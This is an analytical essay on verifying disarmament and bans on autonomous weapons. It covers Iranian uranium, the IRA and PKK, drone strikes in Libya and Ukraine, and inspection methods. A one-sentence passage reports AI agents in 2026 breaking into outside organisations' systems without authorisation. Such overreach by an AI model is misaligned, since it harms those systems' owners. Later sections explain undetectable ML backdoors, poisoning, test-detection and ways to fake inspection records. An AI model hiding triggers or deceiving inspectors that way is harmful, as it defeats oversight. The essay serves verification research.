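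The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. According to a later IAEA report, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and soon withdrew its staff for their safety. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared that agreement void in November. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and heavy fighting lasted until April.

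At the end of 2026 the IAEA cannot say where Iran's most dangerous nuclear material is. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that, according to the agency's confidential assessment of 13 November, inspectors have been unable to verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or some 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The highly enriched uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) adds that inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other site. The board referred Iran to the Security Council the same month.

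Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that the figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for 13 June 2025, not a current inventory. It also describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to see the plant the next day, when the bombing started, and they still do not know exactly where it is. The agency can therefore no longer rule out that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, though none of this proves that it has.

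Iran says that its attackers used the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Military action has twice followed findings by the agency, but this does not show that inspectors helped choose the targets, and Israel and the United States had their own spies and satellites. Iran also says that the US government's offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work could tempt inspectors to spy. Whether or not these charges are true, a government that expects more bombing has a reason to hide its uranium even if it does not intend to build a bomb. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, a deputy foreign minister told Iranian television that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

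The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has proposed that inspectors return gradually. If they return, they will have to use records and measurements to reconstruct what happened while there were no inspections, as inspectors had to in South Africa. Some of the records and material may lie under rubble, and the work would need cooperation that Iran now refuses.

### The IRA's unpublished inventory

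The Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought for almost thirty years to end British rule in Northern Ireland. After the 1998 peace agreement, it would not hand its weapons to the British because that would look like surrender. Its unionist opponents would not take its word that it had disposed of them. The British and Irish governments appointed an independent commission, led by the Canadian general John de Chastelain, to verify the disposal. By law, people who gave up weapons were protected from prosecution, and the commission agreed to keep the details of each disposal secret.

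The secrecy nearly ended the process. In October 2003 de Chastelain announced that he had watched the IRA put a substantial quantity of arms beyond use, but he could not disclose the amount or the method. David Trimble, then the main unionist leader, had expected more and halted the next political steps the same day. A year later his rival Ian Paisley demanded photographs, but the IRA refused because it considered them humiliating.

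The solution was to add witnesses whom the two communities might believe. In September 2005 a Catholic priest, Alec Reid, and a Methodist minister, Harold Good, stood beside the commissioners as the IRA disposed of its remaining weapons. They could confirm that the weapons were real and that the general was describing honestly what he saw, but not that these were all the weapons the IRA had. To check that, the commission compared its own inventory with estimates from the British and Irish security forces, and it concluded that the IRA had given up its whole arsenal. The commission published this conclusion but not the inventory, much as the information barriers that physicists designed for warheads show a result without revealing the measurements behind it.

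Paisley was not convinced and complained that the IRA had approved the witnesses. He nevertheless entered government with the IRA's political allies in May 2007. By then a separate monitoring body had spent three years reporting on the IRA's activities, including whether it still recruited, trained or planned attacks, and had found that it had abandoned terrorism. Its reports may have reassured unionists more than any count of rifles. In 2015 the British government judged that the IRA's leadership still existed and had access to some weapons, so the disposal was probably not complete. It still met Nitze's standard, since the IRA did not go back to war.

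### The PKK's withdrawal

A comparable process is under way between Turkey and the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that fought the Turkish state for four decades. The conflict killed at least 40,000 people. The PKK announced its dissolution in May 2025, and some of its members burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq that July. In October 2026 it said it had withdrawn its last fighters from Turkey. Daily Sabah's *PKK abandons more shelters in Iraq as terror-free Türkiye gains pace* (2026) reports that the group left four positions in northern Iraq on 8 October and another 14 on 18 November. The Turkish defence ministry said it would make the caves and shelters unusable.

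Turkey has no equivalent of de Chastelain. Its own intelligence service monitors the disarmament, as Daily Sabah's *PKK takes small step but terror-free Türkiye still in progress* explains. The newspaper supports the government, but it quotes a Turkish researcher, Sibel Düz, who warns that leaving a camp is not the same as disarming and that Turkey must rule out a "tactical retreat". Film of fighters walking out of a tunnel shows that the tunnel is empty, but not where they have taken their guns. The newspaper says the PKK used an earlier peace process, which collapsed in 2015, to stockpile weapons.

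In August 2026 the Turkish parliament passed a limited amnesty for former fighters. According to *Pēc gadu desmitiem ilguša konflikta vēsturisks pavērsiens* ("A historic turning point in a decades-long conflict"), from the Latvian outlet Jauns.lv, the amnesty takes effect only after the security services confirm that the PKK and its affiliates have disarmed and dissolved, and the National Security Council endorses the finding. The PKK must therefore disarm and dissolve before its fighters receive amnesty, and its opponent, the Turkish state, judges whether it has done so. On Walter's evidence, rebels in this position seldom make peace without an outside guarantor.

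In a statement reported in Shafaq News' *PKK* (2026), the PKK said that it had withdrawn to leave the Turkish government no excuse for delay, and that the treatment of its jailed founder, Abdullah Öcalan, would show whether Ankara was serious. The amnesty law does not settle his fate. An independent commission could help both sides. Turkey's public might trust it more than the PKK's word, and the PKK could appeal to it if Turkey kept finding reasons to withhold confirmation.

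Some of the PKK's allies are joining regular armies. Daily Sabah's *Integration underway for another PKK-linked group, this time in Iraq* (2026) reports that the group's Syrian wing announced its dissolution after merging with the Syrian security forces, and that in October Iraq said a PKK-linked militia in Sinjar would disarm and join the Iraqi army. A militiaman who hands in his rifle may get another as a soldier and serve beside his old comrades. Turkey would therefore learn little about these groups by counting weapons, and would have to find out whose orders they follow.

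## Evidence from autonomous weapons in use

After a drone strike, investigators may have to establish whether anyone ordered the drone to hit that particular target. Attempts to do this in Libya and Ukraine produced evidence of very different quality.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives onto its target and explodes. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. In the spring of 2020 the UN-backed government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of its rival, Khalifa Haftar. A panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council (2021) that drones had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops.

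Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the panel, which attributed the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel added that the autonomous systems' programming let them attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

The panel did not say that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time, though several publications suggested this. Because the panel wrote "or", it is unclear which weapon hit which convoy, and a drone that doesn't require a data link may still have been using one. The panel mentioned "significant casualties" in a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

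The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, and its table of breaches lists Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2, which it identified on 27 May 2020. To establish that breach, it had to show that the drone had reached Libya, but not who or what had chosen the targets. In *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, complained of "scant technical detail".

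Statements from the manufacturer, STM, don't settle the matter either, because a company has a commercial reason to exaggerate its product's abilities and a legal reason to deny an autonomous attack. STM had advertised that the Kargu-2 used machine learning to attack vehicles and people. After the panel's findings became known, it denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

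Experts disagreed about the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought it strongly implied that machine learning had been used in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, and noted that howitzers and long-range missiles had also been used, which made it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Even Kallenborn said, in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), that the drone could attack people autonomously but nobody knew whether it had.

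More technical detail about the drone used in Libya might have shifted the argument to what counts as an autonomous weapon. UNIDIR suggests that the drone's software may only have locked onto moving objects and followed them, which would make it more like a heat-seeking missile. Israel's Harpy, a weapon from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any air defence radar it detects. If the Harpy counts as autonomous, there was little new in the Libyan case.

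### Three kinds of autonomy in Ukraine

Drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine automate different parts of an attack. Some automate navigation by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps, which is useful when the enemy jams satellite positioning. A drone can navigate this way whether a person or a program has chosen its target.

The second is terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a target on the screen and the software steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator, described this function to Business Insider, whose report was relayed in *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль* (2026) ("Ukrainian drones have learned to hit a target") by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that researchers at the Center for Strategic and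 International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, found that terminal guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One or two drones now often do the work of eight or nine, and a guidance module costs $50 to $100.

Terminal guidance makes it harder for an investigator to tell whether a drone chose its own target. If the drone flew its last kilometre in radio silence, a person may still have chosen the target before the drone lost contact.

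Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which drones launched from trucks attacked Russian air bases, is hard to classify. Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. People chose the air bases and planned the routes, but the public account does not establish whether they also chose each aircraft.

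The third kind is autonomous target selection, and accounts conflict on how common it is. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that CSIS had found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that could find, select and attack targets by itself. In August, Zhluktenko said that the systems then in use still largely had a human in the loop. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions self-targeting trials with the V2U, a Russian drone in combat since February 2025. It also mentions Ukrainian quadcopters that killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. The accounts may differ partly because some count trials and others don't.

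### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of autonomous target selection is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from a New York Times investigation.

The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators who examined wreckage from this and other strikes found cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which Russia had not encrypted. The minicomputers held pictures of the terrain for navigation, and their code let the investigators work out what kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and left the software to pick a final target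 there, such as a propane tank.

Each finding weakens a different alternative explanation. The drone had no antenna, so an operator could not have steered it by radio. Control through an optical fibre, which some drones in this war use, would also produce no radio signals, so investigators would need to rule that out too. The code matters most because it listed types of object. If an operator had picked one particular tank before launch, the drone would not have needed to recognise tanks in general.

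All of this evidence came through Ukraine, which is a party to the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters modules from two drones that had failed to explode, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. Tom's Hardware reports that this drone hit the wall of an apartment building first, so the point of impact does not establish what the software had selected. The target is inferred from the drone's code and route.

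Human operators also made part of the decision. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says they directed the aircraft towards a specific place. People therefore selected the target if it was the petrol station, but software selected it if it was a tank. The case probably meets the definition from the Geneva talks, since the software chose within a class of objects, but Russia could argue that its operators had chosen the objective.

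Ukraine has hung plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, so its commanders evidently believe that Russian weapons use it to find targets. Ukraine has also tested its own system that selects targets in occupied Crimea. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

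### Kallenborn's checks after an attack

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes investigations of this kind as the main way to verify limits on autonomous weapons. Arms inspectors usually look for production, which makes sense for nuclear weapons because making them requires rare materials and large plants. Building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Kallenborn would therefore look for evidence that a state is using or has used a forbidden weapon.

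Crashed drones are the most useful source of evidence. Their memory chips may hold flight logs, altitude data, pictures and video. If a drone seems unable to receive remote commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously. An AI chip is weaker evidence, because a drone can use the same chip for navigation or terminal guidance. Kallenborn thinks the absence of such a chip is strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. That is true of drones that recognise vehicles or people by sight, but a weapon that homes in on radar signals, such as the Harpy, can find its own targets without AI.

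The pattern of an attack can also suggest that the weapons were autonomous. One person is unlikely to control hundreds of drones at once, though drones following programmed routes could give the same impression. The evidence is stronger if the drones change their behaviour together when something unexpected happens. Speed is another clue, since software can react faster than people. But terminal guidance reacts just as fast once an operator has marked a target, so speed is most informative when the target appeared only a moment before the drone turned towards it.

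Intercepted orders, official policies and training may add context. An army that relies on autonomous weapons must train people to use them and must write rules for when they may do so.

Kallenborn concedes that forensic work often yields only clues. A military drone may destroy itself, its memory may be encrypted, and investigators may have no clean copy of its software for comparison. A could also mislead investigators by giving every drone an antenna and sending it meaningless signals. B, which holds the wreckage, could fake evidence against A by removing an antenna or loading incriminating code. Neutral investigators would have to reach the site early or trust whoever collected the pieces.

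The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia may also have been unusually informative because Russia had left the modules unencrypted. No treaty specifically bans what Russia was testing there, and a state that had signed a ban would have much more reason to make its drones unreadable.

### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

Evidence from wreckage is limited to what happens to survive an attack. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose that states instead create evidence every time they use a remotely operated weapon. They thought it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, so they looked for a way to prove afterwards that a person had given the command.

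Under their plan, a state registers its remotely operated weapons with an international treaty body. Each operator's console records the video and data the operator sees, incoming commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon works only with physical keys held by the operator and the responsible commander, and these keys add their holders' identity codes to the record.

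The state keeps the recording, but a device attached to the console computes a hash of it, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. The device stores the hash with the exact time of the command to attack. Anyone with the recording can compute the same hash, but changing a single bit of the recording would produce a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the hash. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because both sides can inspect its design.

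The console then sends the hash over the radio link to a second glass box on the weapon, which records when the hash arrives and when the weapon fires. If the command came before the weapon fired and its hash reached the weapon, the weapon was in contact with that console at the time. Inspectors visit periodically to check the boxes and copy the hashes into the treaty body's archive, where they would be meaningless to a thief.

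If another state later alleges an autonomous attack, the treaty body asks the accused state for the recording of that strike, computes its hash and compares it with the one in the body's archive. The accused state can also release only selected details, but the recording device would have to hash each part separately, because a hash of the whole recording cannot authenticate a fragment. The device would also have to add a random number to short items, such as an operator's code, before hashing them. Otherwise, the accusing state could find the code by hashing every possible one.

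Gubrud and Altmann designed the second box for weapons that fire a missile or a gun. A drone that explodes on its target usually destroys any box it carries. The drone could send a receipt to the console before impact, but jamming might block the receipt, and the treaty body would then have to rely on the console's record alone.

### A disputed strike

Suppose A and B have banned autonomous drones and adopted this system. During a border clash on 3 May, one of A's drones destroys a radar truck belonging to B. B finds a powerful processor and encrypted memory in the wreckage, and B's radio monitors picked up nothing during the drone's last half-minute. B accuses A of a violation. A replies that an operator chose the truck and that terminal guidance took over when B jammed the link.

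Both accounts fit the wreckage. Suppose B put the probability of an autonomous attack at 40 per cent beforehand. It would expect evidence like this with probability 0.9 if software chose the truck, and 0.6 if an operator did. By Bayes' rule, its estimate rises to

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5.

The treaty body copied the hash for this strike on 1 June and now asks A for the recording. A releases twenty seconds of video, in which an operator marks the truck 42 seconds before it explodes. The hash matches the treaty body's copy. If an honest A would release a matching record 95 per cent of the time, and a guilty A could produce a convincing fake 10 per cent of the time, B's estimate of the probability that A is guilty falls from 50 to about 10 per cent. B learns this without seeing A's maps or the rest of the mission.

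A might instead refuse to share the video, saying that it would reveal how good its cameras are. If an honest A would refuse only 5 per cent of the time and a guilty one 90 per cent, a refusal raises B's estimate of the probability that A is guilty to about 95 per cent. But if the video were sensitive and an honest A would refuse 30 per cent of the time, the estimate would rise only to 75 per cent. The treaty could make refusal itself a violation, and give honest states less reason to refuse by letting them show the recording to a few neutral experts.

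The strike might also have no hash. A may have used an unregistered drone, or B may have launched a captured one at its own truck to discredit A. Requiring A to report lost drones by serial number would make it harder for A to falsely claim that B used a captured drone, though in a war A may not know which of its missing drones crashed and which B captured.

### Staged commands and automatic approval

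A hash proves that nobody has altered a recording since the box sealed it, but the recording may already have been false by then. A could have an actor at the console press a button for a target that the software had already chosen, or feed the console old video. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove a command came from a particular person. If a guilty A could fake a convincing record 60 per cent of the time, a matching hash would lower B's estimate of the probability that A is guilty only from 50 to about 39 per cent.

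The time stamp makes fakes harder because A must stage the command before the strike rather than after an accusation. Investigators can also compare the recording with evidence A doesn't control. If the video shows the truck parked facing north, but B's own camera shows it turning onto a road at that moment, the recording is false. South Africa's uranium accounts were similarly convincing because separate organisations had recorded the same events. But B could check only the strikes for which it had its own evidence, and A would keep the boxes between inspections, perhaps for months during a war.

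A could evade the ban more easily by having a real operator approve every target the software proposes. The recording would be genuine and a person would give the command, but the software would have made the decisions. Gubrud and Altmann's rules would forbid this because they require the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise.

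Records could expose careless approval. An operator who accepts 400 targets in a shift, spends two seconds on each and rejects none is probably not judging them. But two seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in an open field, and A could hide careless approval by ordering its operators to wait twenty seconds and reject one target in twenty. The records can show what was on the screen and when the operator pressed the button, but not whether the operator judged the target.

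Such approval may make B little safer than it would be under full autonomy. If 50 operators each approve a target every three seconds, they approve 1,000 a minute. In thirty seconds, A could send all 500 drones it needs to overwhelm B's air defences. B would gain only the chance to jam the links between operators and drones before the operators finished.

### Surprise attacks

Evidence that arrives after an attack can deter violations whose benefits are small. Suppose A would gain 1 from an autonomous strike on a border post, but would lose 3 through sanctions and the loss of allies if the violation were proved. If investigators would prove it 60 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 1.8. That exceeds the gain by 0.8, so A has reason to keep to the ban.

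The same penalty would not deter A from a surprise attack that it expected to win the war. If victory were worth 10 to A, it would attack even if it were certain to lose 3 from the penalty. If B were defeated, it might be unable to impose even that penalty, and other governments might prefer to trade with the winner. In Fearon's first-strike condition, a later investigation would not reduce A's chance of winning if it attacked first.

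Gubrud and Altmann claim only that their measures, combined with inspections and forensic work, would be enough for weapons designed to attack people and "nonstrategic military targets". They expect states to need stronger measures for strategic threats. To meet Nitze's standard, B would have to detect the forbidden capability before A used it.

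## Technical studies of inspecting autonomous weapons

To prevent a surprise attack, B has to find A's forbidden drones while they are still in their hangars. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) thinks inspectors could almost never confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously. He did, however, help devise sealed records that could show afterwards who gave the order to attack. He is pessimistic about advance inspection for several technical reasons, and each proposed remedy addresses only some of them.

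### Drones that look the same

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that inspectors under the INF Treaty could use a neutron detector to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the similar-looking SS-25, because the two carried different warheads. If A's piloted and autonomous drones differ only in software, inspectors have no similar physical difference to measure.

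Even armed and civilian drones are becoming harder to tell apart. A large payload used to suggest a weapon, but *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* (Alwardt, 2021) points out that many civilian drones now carry heavy loads for research or freight. A could also remove weapons and software before an inspection and put them back later. Scrapping one model of drone might not help B either, because A could use "middleware" to move a forbidden program to another model. *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control* (Lueck, 2019) describes middleware as a layer of software that lets the same program run on machines with different motors and sensors.

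### Software that changes after the inspection

Even if inspectors check the software on all 500 of A's drones and find nothing forbidden, A can load a forbidden version that evening. At ten minutes per drone, 50 technicians would finish in 100 minutes.

B could not treat every change as a violation, because militaries update their software for ordinary reasons. Lueck cites an update that let the American F-22 fighter fire newer weapons and identify targets better. A ban on updates would leave A's lawful drones with known faults and no defense against new kinds of jamming.

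### Source code and learned models

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions. The translation discards much of what makes the code understandable, so inspectors who copy machine instructions from a drone have to work out what those instructions do, which is slow and uncertain.

If A hands over the source code instead, B doesn't know whether the drone runs that code. Inspectors could compile it themselves and compare the result with the drone's memory, but they would need exactly the same compiler and settings. They would also have to trust the compiler. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that added a backdoor to a program whose source code was clean.

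Learned models are even harder to inspect, because nobody writes their rules. A training program adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called parameters, until the model labels its training pictures correctly. An inspector could read every parameter and still not know how the model would label a new picture.

In Lueck's example, a model gives a picture a 9 per cent chance of showing a car, 72 per cent a person and 19 per cent an animal. The programmer decides how the drone uses these figures. A piloted drone could draw a box around the person and wait for its operator, while an autonomous drone could attack whenever the figure for "person" exceeded 70 per cent. The forbidden step might be a few lines of ordinary code outside the model. Both drones could use the same model, so B could not tell them apart from even a complete explanation of the model.

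### Tests that miss rare situations

B could ask A to demonstrate its drones in trials. If a drone behaves lawfully in 3,000 randomly chosen situations, B can be about 95 per cent confident that it would behave unlawfully in fewer than one in 1,000 situations of the same kind. This is useful evidence about accidental faults, but weak evidence about a drone that A has designed to deceive inspectors.

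A could make the autonomous mode start only when the drone receives a particular string of 40 ones and zeros. There are about 1.1 trillion such strings, so a million random trials would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. Software can also recognise a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them.

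### What B could do with A's code

Fuller access would solve some of these problems, but Alwardt observes that states want inspectors to treat their weapons as black boxes. Their caution is justified, because B could exploit a copy of A's recognition model. It could try thousands of paint patterns on a computer until one made the model mistake a tank for a bus, then paint its tanks that way to fool A's lawful drones. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count this kind of exposure among the main reasons states resist monitoring.

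### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a model's behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that the trainer of a model can sometimes plant one that no feasible inspection will find.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in all the bank's tests, but the company can tell a customer how to alter an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the sum requested, so that the model will approve it.

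The first of the paper's two main results applies to any model but assumes that inspectors can only run the model, not read it. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. When the small details of an input contain a valid signature, the model changes its answer. As long as nobody can forge signatures, inspectors without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers.

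The second result holds even if inspectors have all the parameters and training data, but it covers only some simple models, including networks with a single layer of computation between input and output. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. To detect this, inspectors would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve in practice.

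Suppose the treaty between A and B allows drones to carry a learned safety filter, which must detect an operator's approval in the incoming data before the warhead can arm. If A trained the filter, it could plant a backdoor and later send the drones data containing the key that triggers it. The filter would then arm the warheads without an operator, even though the drones were running exactly the software the inspectors had approved.

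*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the second result to networks with many layers. Even inspectors with unlimited computing power would have little chance of telling a network altered this way from an unaltered one. The networks must meet three conditions: their inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as in digital pictures; their first layer compresses the input using fixed random numbers; and their later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs. Real drone software might not meet the last two.

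Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor also works differently, since it lets the trainer change an input a great deal while the output hardly changes. They note that the 2022 paper did not examine whether people without the key could fool the model just as well. For one of that paper's constructions, people without the key can fool the model even better than the key holder can.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, identified a kind of backdoor that cannot have cryptographic protection. An attacker can "poison" a model by labelling some of its training examples so that it learns to respond to a trigger. Kaneko argues that any procedure that can teach the trigger to a model can also teach it to an inspector. An inspector with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and reconstruct the rule. Experiments on four language models supported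 this argument.

This doesn't overturn the 2022 result, in which the trainer tampers with random numbers rather than labels. It would also be little help to B, because A trains its own models and could write a backdoor directly into the parameters, and A would be unlikely to give B examples of the trigger.

Inspectors may sometimes be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this can work without access to the model's code or parameters, but only if the correct answers follow suitable patterns. The 2022 paper suggested adding random noise to each input to drown out the key. This requires knowing how large the hidden changes can be, and a trainer who expects the noise can plan larger ones. Another suggestion was to verify the whole training process and take the random numbers from a source the trainer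 doesn't control. A would then have to train its military models under B's supervision.

These papers prove what is mathematically possible, but they do not show that any state has hidden such a backdoor in a drone. They are still a good reason not to rely on a learned model alone to keep a drone from attacking. Inspectors can check a mechanical switch or a short conventional program much more easily than a learned model.

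### Violations that nobody ordered

The bank in the loan example is the victim of its model's backdoor. If a foreign supplier trained the software for A's drones, A could be in the same position. A learned model may also make mistakes that neither its supplier nor its owner intended.

States have never had perfect control of their forces. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives an example from the Second World War. Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities, but in August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler began the Blitz. Software adds new ways to lose control. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation from the companies testing them.

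If one of A's drones attacks a border post on its own, B should hesitate to conclude that A has cheated. Suppose B initially puts the chance that A is cheating at 10 per cent, and the chance of such an incident in a given year at 30 per cent if A is cheating and 10 per cent if A is honest. One incident would raise B's estimate that A is cheating to 25 per cent. A could lower that estimate by grounding that type of drone and letting neutral experts examine the fault, which a state that relied on the forbidden mode would be reluctant to do.

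### Banning all armed uncrewed vehicles

Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, whether remotely piloted or autonomous, would be best for both security and verification. Inspectors would look for bomb bays, machine guns, and hard points, the fittings under the wings or fuselage that hold weapons. They would also watch military exercises, as inspectors did under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The former adversary would have to give inspectors access to its bases but not to its software.

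The rule would be simple, since any armed drone would be a violation. Lamberth and Scharre find that states at war have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Breakout would also be slower, because A would have to fit weapons to its drones as well as load a file.

A could most easily evade inspection by using drones that lack the features inspectors look for. A small drone that dives onto its target can carry its explosive inside its body, and a delivery drone can drop a grenade as easily as a parcel. Inspectors might therefore have to open drones and search for stocks of explosives.

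The main objection to the ban is that A and B would have to give up the piloted drones they flew in the war, even if a third country kept its own. Altmann wrote in 2024 that about 40 countries had armed drones and would not give them up any time soon. He now favours banning only autonomous weapons, with exceptions for some close-range defences, and checking the records of attacks afterwards. He thought such a preventive ban was still possible, but perhaps for only a few more years.

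### Limits on size, payload and behaviour

Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states limit features that are observable and hard to change, such as weight, range or payload. If governments feared swarms of small drones that attack people, they could ban all small armed drones, regardless of their software. Cold War treaties used the same method when they limited whole classes of missile, not just those with nuclear warheads.

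Suppose A and B ban armed drones weighing less than 25 kilograms. Inspectors would need little more than a set of scales and would learn almost nothing about A's software. A would need larger drones to overwhelm B's air defences, and these cost more, take up more space and are easier to see on radar. But A could still make those larger drones autonomous. It could also keep small civilian drones in one warehouse and explosives in another. The ban would also cover cheap piloted attack drones, which an army with little artillery might depend on.

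States could instead regulate behaviour. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous ships act near other vessels, including how armed ones signal that they are about to use force. B could check compliance from outside, and A could use any software. But A could change its drones' behaviour overnight with an update. The method also fails for anything B can't observe, such as the use of AI in nuclear command.

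A and B might agree never to fly more than 20 drones at once within 50 kilometres of the border. B's radar could check this, and A would give up only large exercises and massed patrols there. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in half an hour. The first violation B saw might be the attack itself, leaving B just enough time to alert its crews.

### Machine learning as an aid to inspectors

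AI may help inspectors check these physical limits. Lueck describes a program that distinguishes uranium mills from copper mills in satellite pictures by the features of individual buildings and the size of the site. Researchers at University College London have trained another program to find weapons in X-rays of sealed freight containers. In the Bochum Verification Project, roadside sensors classified military vehicles by the sound of their engines, with success rates between 69 and 98 per cent. Lueck thinks machine learning could make the results more consistent when rain or other noise interferes.

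B could use similar programs to search for undeclared drone stores or detect the sound of drones near the border. Suppose A ships 10,000 containers in a year and ten of them hold forbidden drones. A program that flags 90 per cent of those ten containers and 1 per cent of the rest would produce nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Human inspectors would still have to open about 109 containers, rather than all 10,000.

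The scans would also show B what else was in the containers, but would not otherwise restrict A's lawful military activity. A could evade the scans by shipping drones in parts or by disguising its cargo to mislead the program. The scans could not show B which software a drone would run once unpacked.

AI might eventually help inspect the software too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists zero-knowledge code review among the checks that AI could make possible. Ideally, B would learn only whether A's code complied. Both states would have to trust the reviewing system, which might have a backdoor of its own.

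### Mittelsteadt's verification zones

Mittelsteadt tries to reduce how much of a drone inspectors need to see. He divides its electronics into "quarantine zones", which stay secret and might contain any kind of AI, and "verification zones", which inspectors may examine. The parts that release or detonate the weapon belong in a verification zone. Inspectors trace every path by which a command can reach those parts. If all paths lead back to a human operator, the AI elsewhere in the drone cannot order an attack.

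A drone's parts have to communicate, so he proposes a checkpoint between the zones, a short program that accepts some messages and blocks others. For example, it might let the navigation software send coordinates to the weapon but accept the command to fire only from the operator.

This would let inspectors find an open connection between the secret software and the trigger without reading A's navigation or camera software. It permits piloted attacks and many other uses of AI. But few existing drones have such clear internal divisions, so A might have to redesign its drones, and the checkpoint could slow them down. Mittelsteadt also accepts that greater openness would make the drones more vulnerable to hackers.

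A could evade the check by having a program, rather than a person, send the command from a registered console on the ground. The checkpoint can establish only that the command came from that console, so inspectors would have to examine the consoles as well.

Terminal guidance creates another gap. Suppose an operator marks a truck and authorises the attack, then the radio link fails. The drone's AI keeps sending new coordinates as the truck moves. If the AI switches to a different truck, the checkpoint receives only another set of permitted coordinates. The treaty could require a new command whenever the target moved too far from the marked position, but jamming could then stop lawful attacks.

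### Looking for AI chips

Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for AI chips, which do many simple calculations at once. If the weapon's electronics don't contain or connect to any, AI probably does not control the weapon. Inspectors would see circuit boards but no code, so A would reveal fewer secrets than in a software inspection.

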